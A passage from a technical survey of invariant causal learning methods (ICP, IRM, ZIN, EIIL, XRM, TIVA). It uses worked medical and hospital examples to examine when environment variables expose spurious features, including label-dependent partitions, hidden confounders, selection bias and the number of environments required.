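The stable and unstable features have switched roles. Invariant causal prediction rejects the empty set and {X_v}, accepts {X_s} and {X_v, X_s}, and returns their intersection, {X_s}. Its output therefore includes the drug as a cause of the disease it treats. The method's guarantee does not apply because the set of true causes is not invariant here. ZIN keeps both features at every λ because together they incur no penalty.

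An environment variable made by clustering features can also be an effect of the label, because some of those features may be. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) clusters the features of MetroPT-3, one of its four benchmarks, and measures how much information the environments share with the features, the labels and the model's predictions. On MetroPT-3, the environments shared 0.161 more information with the predictions than with the labels, whereas the difference was at most 0.003 on the other three benchmarks. These measurements can detect dependence, but they cannot show whether the clustered features are causes or effects of the label.

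Building environments from one feature at a time can also fail to distinguish causes of the label from its effects. *A step towards the applicability of algorithms based on invariant causal learning* (2023) generates environments for each feature separately and accepts the feature as a cause if the joint distribution differs between environments but the distribution of the label given the feature does not. If the environments depend on that feature alone, an effect of the label passes the second check as easily as a cause does, because the environment adds no information about the label once the feature is known.

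### Partitions computed from the label or the index

Lin and colleagues list three kinds of partition that violate the fixed-mechanism condition, in Corollary 1 of ZIN. The partition may be a function of Y, of X and Y together, or of each example's index in the dataset. In each case they take the function to be injective, meaning that different inputs give different outputs, so anyone who knows the environment can work out the label. Hence

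H(Y given X_v and the environment) = 0

H(Y given X_v), however, is above zero because, by assumption, the other features add information about the label. The difference penalizes the invariant features, so Proposition 1 applies.

A row index carries no information about the label if the order of the file is arbitrary. But a method that uses the labels to assign each row to an environment separately can put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. EIIL can do this because it fits a separate assignment probability for each training example.

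Timestamps accurate to the second can give ZIN the same freedom, because almost every example has its own and a flexible enough partition function could use them as row numbers. Grouping the timestamps into a few long blocks limits this, as does using a small network like the two-layer one with 32 hidden units that Lin and colleagues used.

### Why partitions based on model errors can still work

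EIIL nevertheless does well on coloured MNIST, where its partition depends on both the image and the label. An example with the pooled data from process A shows why. The reference model predicts Y from X_s alone, and the partition puts the examples it classifies correctly in one environment and its errors in the other. The table shows how often Y = 1 in each environment when a given feature equals 1, for this partition and two others.

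| Partition | Given X_v = 1 | Given X_s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of a model that uses X_s | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 0 |
| Errors of a model that uses X_v | 1 and 0 | 0.85 and 0.85 |
| The label itself | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The first partition is ideal, although computing it requires Y. In process A, whether X_s matches Y is random and unrelated to Y or X_v. An error therefore marks a case where noise made X_s differ from the label, and that noise is not an effect of the label. The non-descendant rule is thus sufficient but not necessary, because some functions of Y also satisfy the fixed-mechanism condition.

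The objective has to produce this partition, not a split by label. Creager and colleagues show that if instability is measured separately at each value of the reference model's score, a split by label maximizes it, though other splits can too. Their gradient-based version instead uses the slope of the loss with respect to IRMv1's single rescaling factor. For a binary label with the usual logistic loss, scaling up the scores lowers the loss on correctly classified examples and raises it on errors, so the partition with the largest slopes separates these two groups.

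All this assumes that the reference model's errors come from the spurious feature alone, which is the extra assumption behind EIIL's mixed results on the digits. If they come from X_v, the second row of the table applies. The errors must also be equally common for both labels. Suppose doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of sick patients and withhold it from only 70% of healthy ones. Among exposed patients, the share with the disease is then 0.79 where drug and disease match and 0.5 where they don't, so the invariant feature becomes unstable too.

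*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods based on errors can meet the first requirement only with very precise control of the reference model's capacity. Its main example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training images show the bird against its usual background of land or water. With an earlier method of this kind, accuracy on the worst group reached 79% when training of the reference model stopped at exactly the right moment, and 68% otherwise. Finding that moment requires validation data with known environments, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

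XRM, a method from Pezeshki and colleagues, deliberately makes the reference model worse. It trains two networks on separate random halves of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example it has not trained on, XRM is likely to flip the example's label to match the mistake. With two classes and a confidence of 0.9, the probability of a flip is 0.8. The networks increasingly rely on whatever they learned first and most easily, which Pezeshki and colleagues expect to be the spurious feature. XRM then assigns each example to an environment based on whether either network misclassifies it.

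They tested these environments mainly with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to do well on its worst group. Over seven datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.1% with XRM's environments and 70.1% with human annotations. The whole difference comes from Coloured MNIST, and the other six datasets average about 80% with either. This is good evidence that the assumption often holds on standard benchmarks, but it isn't evidence against Corollary 1, because group DRO does not need the label mechanism to look the same across groups. It deliberately splits the data by label as well as by environment, with a separate group for each combination.

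### Searching for features independent of the label

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method that avoids using the label to form environments. TIVA looks for a function u(X) of the features that is independent of the label Y, then partitions the data by u(X) to maximise ZIN's penalty. The independence condition is appealing because an analyst can test it without knowing which features are invariant.

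They state in Lemma 1 that this independence implies the fixed-mechanism condition, assuming faithfulness. Under faithfulness, a variable that Y affects must be statistically dependent on Y. So if u(X) is independent of Y, it is not a descendant of Y, and the fixed-mechanism condition follows from the local Markov property.

The argument works when u selects whole features, the case the identification theorem covers, but it can fail when u combines features. In process A, let D equal 1 when X_v and X_s agree. They agree in 67.5% of cases whether Y is 0 or 1, so D is independent of Y. But when X_v = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.94 if D = 1 and 0.35 if D = 0. D is an effect of Y through X_s, but its dependence on Y cancels exactly unless X_v is known. With D as the partition, the penalty is 0.30 bits for X_v alone and zero for the pair X_v and X_s. Independence from the label is therefore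 not enough without faithfulness, and a search over arbitrary functions can find functions that violate faithfulness.

This matters for the version of TIVA designed for images, which learns u as a neural network and whose training does not exclude a function like D. One network produces a code from the image, and a second is trained to predict the label from that code. The first is trained to make that prediction impossible while keeping enough information in the code to help reconstruct the image.

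The version for tables has a different weakness. It trains a predictor with an adjustable gate on each feature and a penalty for open gates, then defines environments using the features whose gates have closed. A gate can close because its feature is redundant. If a table records the same drug dose twice, the predictor can use one copy and close the gate on the other, which may then define the environments.

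Requiring the variable to be independent of the label Y also excludes many valid variables. If one hospital treats more exposed patients than another, it also has more sick patients, so TIVA would reject hospital as an environment variable even if the risk at a given exposure is the same in both. Invariant causal prediction needs environments across which the distribution of Y differs, because the empty set of predictors passes its invariance test whenever the environments are independent of Y.

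TIVA still needs the data to include a useful variable. In one simulation, the spurious feature's agreement with the label fell from 99.9% to 70% halfway through, and time was among the features. TIVA's worst test accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 85.4% for ZIN, which received time as Z, and 57.3% for ERM. When Tan and colleagues replaced time with random noise, which is also independent of the label, TIVA's worst accuracy fell to 55.0%.

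### Time order as evidence

The best evidence that the label does not affect Z is usually background knowledge. The simplest kind is time order, because a value fixed before the label existed cannot be its effect. Geography sometimes supports the same conclusion. For example, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) uses the continent as the environment variable in a study of national fertility rates, assuming that fertility does not determine which continent a country is on.

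Time is a natural candidate for Z because, in a series sampled at fixed intervals, no variable can affect when an observation is made. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* treats blocks of consecutive observations as the standard case of environments estimated from variables the label does not affect. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) looks for relations that stay the same over time, without requiring known environments.

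A database timestamp can be an unreliable choice of environment, because the label can influence when somebody creates the record. Suppose a clinic scans one sick and one healthy patient every day for 60 days. Radiologists sign off the sick patients' scans the same day and the healthy patients' scans 30 days later. Splitting by scan date at the end of day 30 gives two groups that are each 50% sick. Splitting by sign-off date at the same point puts 30 sick patients and no healthy ones in the first group, and 30 sick and 60 healthy patients in the second. The share of sick patients appears to drop from 100% to 33%, although the mix of patients scanned stayed the same.

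The date of the label can also mislead. A hospital may record the diagnosis a week after choosing the scanner, but the disease came before both. If Y is the disease, the choice of scanner is an effect of Y. If Y is the recorded diagnosis, the disease is a cause of both Y and the choice of scanner. The scanner is a bad environment label in either case.

A choice made before the outcome can still depend on what people expect to happen. Suppose Y is whether a patient's condition worsens next month, and a doctor who predicts this correctly 90% of the time uses that prediction to assign the scanner today. Next month's outcome cannot affect today's choice, but the data can have the same distribution as in the first scanner example, with 0.964 on one machine and 0.25 on the other. The doctor bases the prediction on signs that also help determine the outcome. The scanner may still be a valid environment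 label if X_v includes those signs, but if nobody recorded them, they are a hidden common cause of Z and Y, which time order cannot rule out.

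## How exogenous the variable has to be

Tossing a coin for each patient would have kept unrecorded signs of illness from influencing the choice of scanner. Metadata rarely come from coin tosses, though, so an analyst needs to know what weaker guarantee is enough. There are three standards, from strict to lenient:

- **Randomised.** A chance mechanism unrelated to the system sets Z, as in a clinical trial.
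- **Exogenous.** No variable in the system affects Z, and Z shares no hidden cause with any of them.
- **Separated.** Y is independent of Z given X_v, which is the fixed-mechanism condition. Z may still have causes inside the system.

Lin and colleagues require only separation, meaning that X_v d-separates the side information from the label or that no path joins the two. They advise using as much side information as meets this condition. The stricter standards are useful mainly as reasons to believe in separation, because people often know how Z came about but can't list every hidden cause of Y. Even randomising Z does not guarantee separation. If Z is a diagnostic threshold randomised in a trial, for example, it directly changes how the label is assigned.

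### The assumptions of Joint Causal Inference

Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, state the stricter requirements precisely. They divide the variables into system variables, here the features and the label, and context variables, such as the laboratory, the time of day or the patient population. The analyst pools the data from all contexts, adds the context variables as extra columns and runs an ordinary causal discovery algorithm. Assumption 0 is compulsory and the others are optional:

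- **Assumption 0 (joint model).** A single structural causal model generates the context and system variables together. It may include hidden common causes and some kinds of feedback loop.
- **Assumption 1 (exogeneity).** No system variable causes any context variable.
- **Assumption 2 (complete randomised context).** No context variable shares a hidden common cause with any system variable.
- **Assumption 3 (generic context model).** Every two context variables share a hidden common cause, and no context variable directly causes another.

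Here, a variable is exogenous if it meets Assumptions 1 and 2. Assumption 3 is a convenience that removes the need to learn how the context variables affect one another, and it has no effect when there is only one.

Assumption 1 is often easy to defend, for example when the context is age or an intervention that someone chose before taking any measurements. It can fail when a doctor examines a patient before choosing a treatment. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) gives an example from climate science. Soil moisture and temperature interact differently in dry and wet soil, but rain can turn dry soil wet, so the system itself changes the context. Such contexts can look like time periods. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) points out that a slowly changing system variable may cross a threshold only rarely, which produces long regimes.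 An analyst who uses periods with different behaviour as environments may therefore be splitting the data on a system variable.

Assumption 2 is harder to defend. Mooij and colleagues discuss an experiment on immune cells in which stirring the liquid before dividing it into batches made each cell's batch effectively random. This justifies the assumption for the batch number but not for the chemical added to each batch, because the lab assistant or the time of day may also have differed between batches.

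In the simplest example, a coin toss determines whether a plant gets sugar dissolved in water or nothing. If the analyst records only the sugar, the coin is a hidden common cause of sugar and growth, because it also determines which plants get water. A scanner's serial number can raise the same problem. Suppose a lottery assigns patients to hospitals, and each hospital has its own scanner and radiologist. If the radiologists label scans differently, the label mechanism differs between scanners even though patients were assigned at random.

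Assumptions 0 and 1, plus faithfulness, are enough for invariant causal prediction to return only direct or indirect causes of the label, given unlimited data. Mooij and colleagues prove this for a single context variable. Any feature that belongs to every set separating Z from Y must be an ancestor of Z or of Y. Under Assumption 1, no feature is an ancestor of Z, so the feature must be an ancestor of Y. The follow-up clinic in the previous section violated Assumption 1, which is why the procedure wrongly returned the drug.

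Without Assumption 2, a hidden variable may directly affect both Z and Y. No set of recorded features then separates Z from Y, so the procedure returns nothing, as it does when Z affects Y directly. IRM and ZIN lack this safeguard because they return a predictor even when no set of features is invariant.

### Separation without exogeneity

The previous section derived the fixed-mechanism condition from the local Markov property, and d-separation shows how exogenous Z must be for that derivation to hold. Assume again that X_v contains every direct cause of Y apart from independent noise, and that Z is not a direct cause. Conditioning on X_v then blocks every path from Y to Z that starts with an arrow into Y. A collider blocks every other path, unless Z is an effect of Y.

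An exogenous Z is never an effect of Y, so exogeneity is sufficient under these assumptions. But the argument requires only that Z not be an effect of Y, so Z can be an effect of X_v or share a hidden cause with X_s. The table compares five small graphs, in which H is a hidden variable.

| Graph | Is Z exogenous? | Is Y independent of Z given X_v? |
|---|---|---|
| X_v → Y → X_s ← Z | yes | yes |
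| X_v → Y → X_s ← H → Z | no | yes |
| Z ← X_v → Y → X_s | no | yes |
| X_v → Y ← H → Z | no | no |
| X_v → Y ← Z | yes | no |

Suppose Z and X_s share a hidden cause, such as a hospital's budget, which determines both the scanner model it buys (Z) and how readily its doctors prescribe a drug (X_s). Half the patients attend rich hospitals, where the drug matches the disease in 90% of cases, and half attend poor ones, where it matches in 80%. If the scanner model indicates the budget correctly 90% of the time, the match rates for the two models are 89% and 81%. Grouping patients by scanner model therefore captures most of the variation in the spurious association, even though the scanner has no effect on prescribing.

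As an example of the graph in which Z is an effect of X_v, suppose half of all patients have an exposure that raises the risk of disease from 25% to 75%. An occupational clinic treats 90% of the exposed patients and 10% of the others, and a general clinic treats the rest. Then 70% of patients at the occupational clinic are sick, compared with 30% at the general clinic. Among exposed patients, however, 75% are sick at both clinics.

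Exogeneity matters more when the aim is to discover causes. *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) compares three graphs for an environment E, a feature X and a label Y: E → X → Y, E ← X → Y and E ← X ← Y. All three make Y independent of E given X, so this independence cannot show whether X causes Y. If E is exogenous, only E → X → Y remains, so X must cause Y.

A Z that depends on the features can also mislead when a cause of the label is missing from the data. Suppose unrecorded income affects both a patient's insurance and their risk of disease, and insurance determines which hospital they attend. The disease is then independent of the hospital given insurance, so invariant causal prediction would return insurance as a cause of the disease, although insurance has no effect on the disease.

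### Hidden common causes of the variable and the label

The d-separation argument assumed that X_v contains every direct cause of Y apart from noise. Suppose instead that a hidden variable H also affects Y. If Z has no effect on Y except possibly through X_v and H, then

P(Y = 1 given x and z) = Σ_h P(Y = 1 given x and h) · P(h given x and z)

The first factor on the right does not depend on Z, but the second does if H is more common at one site than at another among patients with the same X_v.

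For example, let H be a genetic variant that raises the risk of disease and is common in families who live near site A. The variant is a cause of the disease, and family ancestry links it to the site. To make ancestry a literal common cause, let H stand for the ancestry that carries the variant. Suppose 80% of the patients at site A and 20% of those at site B have H = 1, and H is independent of the exposure X_v within each site. Among exposed patients, the risk is 0.9 with H = 1 and 0.6 with H = 0. The sites then show these risks among exposed patients:

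- site A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
- site B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

The disease works the same way at both sites, but the recorded cause appears unstable. Suppose the risk among unexposed patients is 0.4 with H = 1 and 0.1 with H = 0, and both sites have equally many patients, half of them exposed. ZIN's penalty on X_v is then 0.032 bits per unit of λ, more than twice its penalty on the spurious feature in process A. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) likewise notes that hidden variables can break the invariance that invariant causal prediction relies on, and proposes a method that does not require this invariance.

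Recording H solves the problem, because exposed patients with the same value of H have the same risk at both sites, either 0.9 or 0.6. An imperfect substitute for H helps only partly. If a questionnaire identifies H correctly for 90% of patients at each site, the difference in risk between the sites among exposed patients with the same answer falls from 0.18 to about 0.08.

### Hidden causes that do no harm

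A hidden cause of Y can have a large effect without breaking the condition. If half the patients at each site have H = 1, the risk among exposed patients is 0.75 at both. The formula shows that, in general, the distribution of H must not depend on Z among examples with the same X_v.

Equal overall shares of H = 1 at the two sites are not enough to make the risk among exposed patients equal. Suppose half the patients at each site have H = 1, but they make up 80% of the exposed patients at site A and only 20% at site B. The risks among exposed patients are again 0.84 and 0.66. Forré proves a general rule that covers the harmless case. If H is invariant given X_v, and Y is invariant given X_v and H, then Y and H are jointly invariant given X_v, and so is Y alone.

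*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* shows that a hidden variable on the causal path from a feature to the label can be harmless too. If X affects a hidden H and H affects Y, leaving H out makes X a direct cause of Y in the graph of the recorded variables. The relation between X and Y stays the same across environments as long as the environments do not change how X affects H or how H affects Y. The result does not cover hidden common causes of X_v and Y, which need separate treatment.

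The same work tests a version of invariant causal prediction on simulated data with two labels, eight recorded features, three hidden variables and two environments. The procedure compares the residual covariances between environments, then uses a standard model selection score to choose among the sets that pass. It identified the correct causes in 92% of 50 runs. The simulated environments never acted on the hidden variables in a way that violated the invariance assumption, so an analyst can't infer from this result whether a real site or year would also satisfy it.

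### Selection into the dataset

A label mechanism that is the same at every site can look different if the sites use different rules for including cases. Suppose 75 of every 100 exposed patients have the disease at both sites. Site A keeps every record, while site B discards half of its negative cases. For every 100 exposed patients, site B then has 75 positive records and 12.5 negative ones, so the share of records with the disease is 0.857, compared with 0.75 at site A.

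In the graph, inclusion in the dataset is a collider between the label and the site:

Y → included ← Z

Analysing only the included records conditions on inclusion, which is a collider, and makes Y depend on Z. Randomly assigning patients to sites would not prevent this, because the selection happens afterwards. Mooij and colleagues assume that there is no selection bias and leave it to future work, so their four assumptions do not cover this problem.

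The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. If inclusion depends only on Y and Z, then for any value of X_v

odds of disease among included patients = odds among all patients × P(included given Y = 1 and z) / P(included given Y = 0 and z)

At site B the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so the odds among exposed patients rise from 3 to 6. If both sites discarded half their negative cases, both would show a risk of 0.857 among exposed patients. That would be an overestimate, but the site would still be a valid environment label. Selection that depends only on X_v and the site is also harmless, because it leaves the share of sick patients unchanged at each value of X_v.

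Selection on an effect of the label can distort the apparent disease rate. Suppose 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones take the drug, and site B discards half the records of patients who do not take it. The site then keeps 92.5% of sick patients and 57.5% of healthy ones, so the disease rate among exposed patients appears to be 83%.

When the inclusion rates are known, weighting can undo the selection. Giving each remaining negative case at site B a weight of two restores the share of 0.75 in the original example. If a site discards all its negative cases, no weighting can recover them.

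### Environments that are not random variables

If we ask whether Z shares a cause with Y, we treat Z as a random variable. Mooij and colleagues do this explicitly, and set the probability of each context to its share of the pooled data. They argue that under reasonable assumptions the conclusions of causal discovery do not depend on those shares. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* also gives the environment a fixed probability distribution. Forré, whose definition needs no such distribution, argues that inventing one turns invariance from a claim about every environment into a claim about a mixture of them.

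Written out for each environment t, transitional conditional independence requires a single conditional distribution Q that satisfies

P_t(Y, X_v) = Q(Y given X_v) · P_t(X_v) for every t

The distribution of the features may change with t, but Q must stay the same. Testing for ordinary independence separately within each environment would not be a substitute, because the environment is constant there and there would be nothing to compare. Forré's definition also applies when a learned representation replaces X_v.

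The mixture proportions do affect training. In the hidden-variant example, the two sites contributed equal numbers of patients and the penalty on X_v was 0.032 bits. If site B supplied only 1% of the patients, the penalty would fall to about 0.0013 bits. The risks among exposed patients would still be 0.84 and 0.66, so the invariance claim would be just as false, but ZIN would barely penalise the violation.

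Treating time as an index also changes what an analyst has to check. Nothing in a hospital causes the date, so it makes little sense to look for a hidden common cause of the date and the diagnosis. The analyst instead has to check whether the unrecorded causes of the diagnosis kept the same distribution over the years among patients with the same X_v, and whether the rules for including patients stayed the same. Time can fail as an environment label if, for example, 80% of patients had H = 1 in 2010 and 20% had it in 2020. The risk among exposed patients would then fall from 0.84 to 0.66, just as it differed between the two sites.

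## The variable must change the spurious association

A variable can meet every requirement so far and still be useless. The coin tossed for each patient produces two statistically identical groups, so comparing them cannot expose an unstable feature. An environment label Z must therefore also meet the variation condition, which requires that every set of features that includes a spurious one relate to the target label differently for at least two values of Z.

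### Why ZIN keeps features that do not vary

Condition 2 of ZIN is a weaker version that covers single features. Lin and colleagues require that for each spurious feature X_s there be a partition ρ and a constant C > 0 such that

H(Y given X_s) − H(Y given X_s and ρ(Z)) ≥ C

Each spurious feature needs only one partition that exposes it, and different features may need different partitions. In practice the requirement is stricter, because the two-stage training fixes a single partition, which must expose every spurious feature.

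Proposition 2 of ZIN describes what happens when some spurious feature incurs no penalty under any partition. The proof compares X_v alone with X_v plus that feature:

1. Neither X_v nor the extra feature incurs a penalty. Lin and colleagues assume that combining two features that are stable under a partition gives a pair that is also stable under it, so the larger set incurs no penalty either.
2. They also assume that every feature carries some information about the label that the others lack. The larger set therefore predicts better.
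3. With a better prediction and no penalty, the larger set has the lower objective value at every λ.

With the coin toss as Z, for example, ZIN keeps both features of process A however large λ is, just as ERM would.

### Checking one feature at a time is not enough

Condition 2 can hold while the variation condition fails. Suppose Z is the region, and two regions differ only in their share of exposed patients, which is 20% in one and 80% in the other. In both regions, the disease Y matches the exposure X_v in 75% of cases, and the drug X_s matches the disease in 85%.

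| Probability of disease | 20% exposed | 80% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Among all patients | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Given X_v = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Given X_s = 1 | 0.753 | 0.913 |
| Given X_v = 1 and X_s = 1 | 0.944 | 0.944 |

A patient who takes the drug is more likely to be sick where the disease is more common, even though doctors prescribe in the same way everywhere. The difference disappears once the exposure is known. In the graph Z → X_v → Y → X_s, conditioning on X_v blocks the only path from Z to Y, and adding X_s does not open another. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the label given all of them does not.

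If each region supplies half the records, the drug alone has a penalty of 0.034 bits per unit of λ, more than twice its penalty in process A, so Condition 2 holds comfortably. But the exposure and the drug together have no penalty, and they leave 0.511 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.811 for the exposure alone. ZIN therefore keeps both at every λ. When the two features disagree, the resulting classifier always follows the drug because it is the stronger evidence. If the drug matched the disease in only 10% of cases at a new hospital, the classifier's accuracy would drop from 85% to 10%, while a classifier based on exposure would stay at 75%.

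Assumption 2 of ZIN rules this case out. It requires a constant δ > 0 such that, for any spurious feature X_1 and any other feature X_2,

H(Y given X_1 and X_2) − H(Y given X_1, X_2 and ρ(Z)) ≥ δ · [ H(Y given X_1) − H(Y given X_1 and ρ(Z)) ]

Under this condition, adding a feature may shrink the penalty on a spurious feature but cannot remove it. In the two regions, the left side is zero and the bracket on the right is 0.034, so no positive δ satisfies the inequality.

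This assumption restricts Z, which must be connected to the spurious features by some route that does not run through X_v. A hospital that treats more exposed patients but prescribes like every other hospital does not qualify, and such hospitals are surely common. Lin and colleagues nevertheless present the assumption as mild. The one exception they discuss is an X_v that predicts the label perfectly, since no other feature can then incur a penalty alongside it. They expect the assumption to hold in most cases because labels usually contain noise, but in the regional example the label is noisy and the assumption still fails.

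The strength of the variation also matters, because weaker variation requires a larger λ. When the model can fit every conditional distribution exactly, Theorem 2 of ZIN guarantees the right answer for any λ above H(Y)/(δC). In process A, δC is the penalty on the pair, 0.0123 bits, so the bound is about 81, although a λ of 24 is enough. If the drug had matched the disease in 84% and 86% of cases instead of 80% and 90%, λ would have to be above about 620. Imperfect fitting adds an upper limit on λ, so when the variation is weak, there may be no value that the theorem allows.

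### Shifting the causes and shifting the effects

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* separates two requirements that people often combine when they ask for "sufficiently diverse" environments. In its model, the spurious features are the descendants of the label.

- **Descendant activation.** Every set that contains a descendant of Y relates to Y differently in at least two environments.
- **Parent activation.** Every set that lacks at least one direct cause of Y relates to Y differently in at least two environments.

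Descendant activation is the variation condition in causal terms. According to the paper, it holds if, for each descendant of the label Y, some environment changes a mechanism on a directed path from Y to that descendant. The two regions do not meet this condition because they differ only upstream of Y. Parent activation holds if, for each direct cause of Y, some environment shifts that cause's distribution given the other causes, and the shift does not cancel out when that cause is left out of the set.

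Theorem 10 of the paper states that if both requirements hold and the label mechanism is fixed, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of Y and no descendant of Y. In the proof, parent activation excludes the sets that lack a direct cause, and descendant activation excludes the sets that contain a descendant of Y. The remaining sets are all invariant by the local Markov property. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set.

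The two main approaches need different halves of this result. Under parent activation, every invariant set contains the direct causes, which are themselves one of these sets, so the intersection that invariant causal prediction returns is right even if some accepted sets also contain effects. ZIN picks the most predictive of the penalty-free sets, so a single penalty-free set that contains an effect can mislead it. The running example has four cases, assuming plenty of data and a large λ:

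| What differs between the values of Z | Invariant causal prediction returns | ZIN keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | X_v and X_s |
| How the label produces X_s | nothing | X_v |
| The distribution of X_v | X_v | X_v and X_s |
| Both | X_v | X_v |

An analyst should therefore look for metadata that shift the label's effects if the goal is a robust predictor, or its causes if the goal is to discover them.

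The theorem is about sets of features, so the stability of a single feature is weak evidence of whether it belongs in the model. If a disease has two causes, the disease's relation to the first cause generally varies between sites where the second is rare and sites where it is common. A true cause can therefore look unstable on its own, as the drug did in the two regions even though the pair was stable.

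Simulations in the same paper agree with the theorem. In eight random models, each with eight features and three direct causes, tests on 1,000 samples accepted the direct causes every time. They also accepted the larger sets without effects, and rejected every incomplete set of causes and every effect tested alone. In two models, however, some other small set also passed.

A second experiment, with four direct causes among 1,000 features, progressively reduced the number of environments that disturbed each cause. Results were scored with the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the returned and true sets of causes and equals 1 for a perfect match. The intersection rule scored 0.41 when every environment except the unperturbed baseline disturbed every cause, 0.15 when each cause was disturbed in only one environment, and 0.03 when no cause was disturbed. The rule failed safely,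 in that it returned almost no features and averaged at most 0.12 false causes per run.

### Changes that cancel out

Changing the causes does not always produce a visible change in the label. Peters and colleagues give a linear example in which Y = X2 + X3 + noise, and X3 = −X2 + ε3. The noise terms ε2, which generates X2, and ε3 have mean zero and the same distribution. There are three environments:

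- Without any intervention, X2 cancels out of the sum, so Y = ε3 + noise.
- With X2 held at 0, X3 equals ε3, so again Y = ε3 + noise.
- With X3 held at 0, Y = ε2 + noise, which has the same distribution.

The experimenters have intervened on both causes, yet Y has the same distribution throughout. The empty set therefore passes the test, and invariant causal prediction returns no causes. This result depends on holding X3 exactly at its mean. If they had held it at 1, the mean of Y would have shifted to 1. The procedure would then have rejected the empty set, {X2} and {X3}, and returned both causes.

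In their other example, the variation is real, but the test does not detect it. Let Y equal X plus noise, and let the second environment multiply X by a random factor A whose square averages 1. If A² is 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, X keeps the same variance, but half its values become exactly zero. A test that compares only means and variances, like the simple residual test, then accepts the empty set, though a test that compares whole distributions would reject it, given enough data.

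Both examples violate faithfulness, and almost any small change to the numbers would break them. Saturation is a more ordinary problem. If one exposure is so high that nearly everyone exposed falls ill, a shift in a second exposure barely changes the disease rate. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* reproduces this with a label mechanism that levels off, and notes that data cannot confirm that such cancellations are absent.

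### How many values the variable needs

Two values can be enough when the method selects whole features. In linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that two environments identify all direct causes of the label if the second randomly disturbs every variable except the label. Intervening on just one direct cause also identifies them all, except for coincidental parameter values, if that cause affects no other direct cause and all the others affect it directly. Intervening on an effect of the label only rules that effect out as a cause, and intervening on a variable unconnected to the rest achieves nothing.

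With few environments, however, several sets are more likely to pass. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, compute a probability for each candidate set instead of accepting or rejecting it. In one of their simulations, two environments left the probability spread over several sets, and adding a third concentrated it on one. They prove that the probability of the wrong sets shrinks exponentially in n · E · μ, where n is the number of samples per environment and E is the number of environments. The quantity μ is the smallest value, over all non-invariant sets, of the average divergence between each environment's distribution of Y given the set's features and the pooled distribution. For environments of equal size, this average divergence equals ZIN's penalty per unit of λ, apart from the choice of units. The non-invariant set with the smallest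 divergence therefore determines both how large λ must be and how much data the analyst needs.

Methods that learn their own features need more environments, because they can combine unstable features into a stable one. Suppose two hospitals treat a disease with two interchangeable drugs. Let Y be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, with both equally common. Each drug's recorded dose, measured from a reference level, equals Y times a strength that depends on the hospital, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

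| | Strength of drug 1 | Strength of drug 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Hospital B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Hospital C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each drug's association with the disease differs sharply between A and B, but the total dose has exactly the same relation to the disease at both. A method that selects whole features would reject the pair, because the best weights differ between the hospitals. A method that learns a representation can add the doses and use the total without penalty. The total classifies 80% of patients correctly at both hospitals, compared with 69% for an invariant feature of strength 0.5. Adding hospital C reveals that the total's relation to the disease also varies, and no other weighted sum of the two doses is stable across all three hospitals.

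Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved the general version in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label shifts the means of both the invariant and the spurious features, but the shift in the spurious features varies by environment. The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features. With unlimited data, IRM's optimum is the best predictor that uses only invariant features if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, apart from degenerate cases, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint exactly and has a lower loss. With two scanners as the environments, for example, IRM is guaranteed to remove only one spurious dimension.

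Arjovsky and colleagues gave an earlier condition, linear general position, which requires more than d − r + d/r environments that differ in enough directions, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation. With ten invariant and ten spurious dimensions, that means more than 12 environments, compared with more than ten for Rosenfeld and colleagues. If the same 20 dimensions generate an image of 1,000 pixels, linear general position requires more than 1,090 environments, while the later condition still requires more than ten. For the linear version of ZIN, Lin and colleagues require at least one partition of Z to produce environments that satisfy linear general position.

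In theory, ZIN can test for invariance across all values of Z with its default of two environments. A set of features is invariant across all values if it passes the test on every two-way split of Z, including each value against all the rest. But freezing one partition before the final training means that invariance is checked only between those two environments. Lin and colleagues found that the number of environments made little difference, but their experiments could not reveal this problem because each had only one main spurious feature.

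Zhou and colleagues reach the same count from a different model, in which the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment but the way the label produces the spurious features changes. Their sufficient condition is that the differences between environments span every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments when k of the d features are invariant. If the label produces the spurious features in the same way in every environment, the invariant features cannot be identified, however much data there is. A large difference in every coordinate is also not enough. For example, hospitals A and B differ by 0.8 on each drug but not at all on the total.

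Their simulations show how much easier it is to select whole features. They used 20 features, four of them invariant, and only four environments. Increasing the largest difference between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the share expected from random selection, to 100%. Four environments is far fewer than the 17 that the spanning condition requires, but each feature in these simulations was either wholly invariant or wholly spurious.

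The evidence from images is less clear. On coloured MNIST, increasing the difference between environments raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%. But it also raised that of ERM, which ignores environments, from 54% to 76%, so most of IRM's gain probably did not come from comparing environments.

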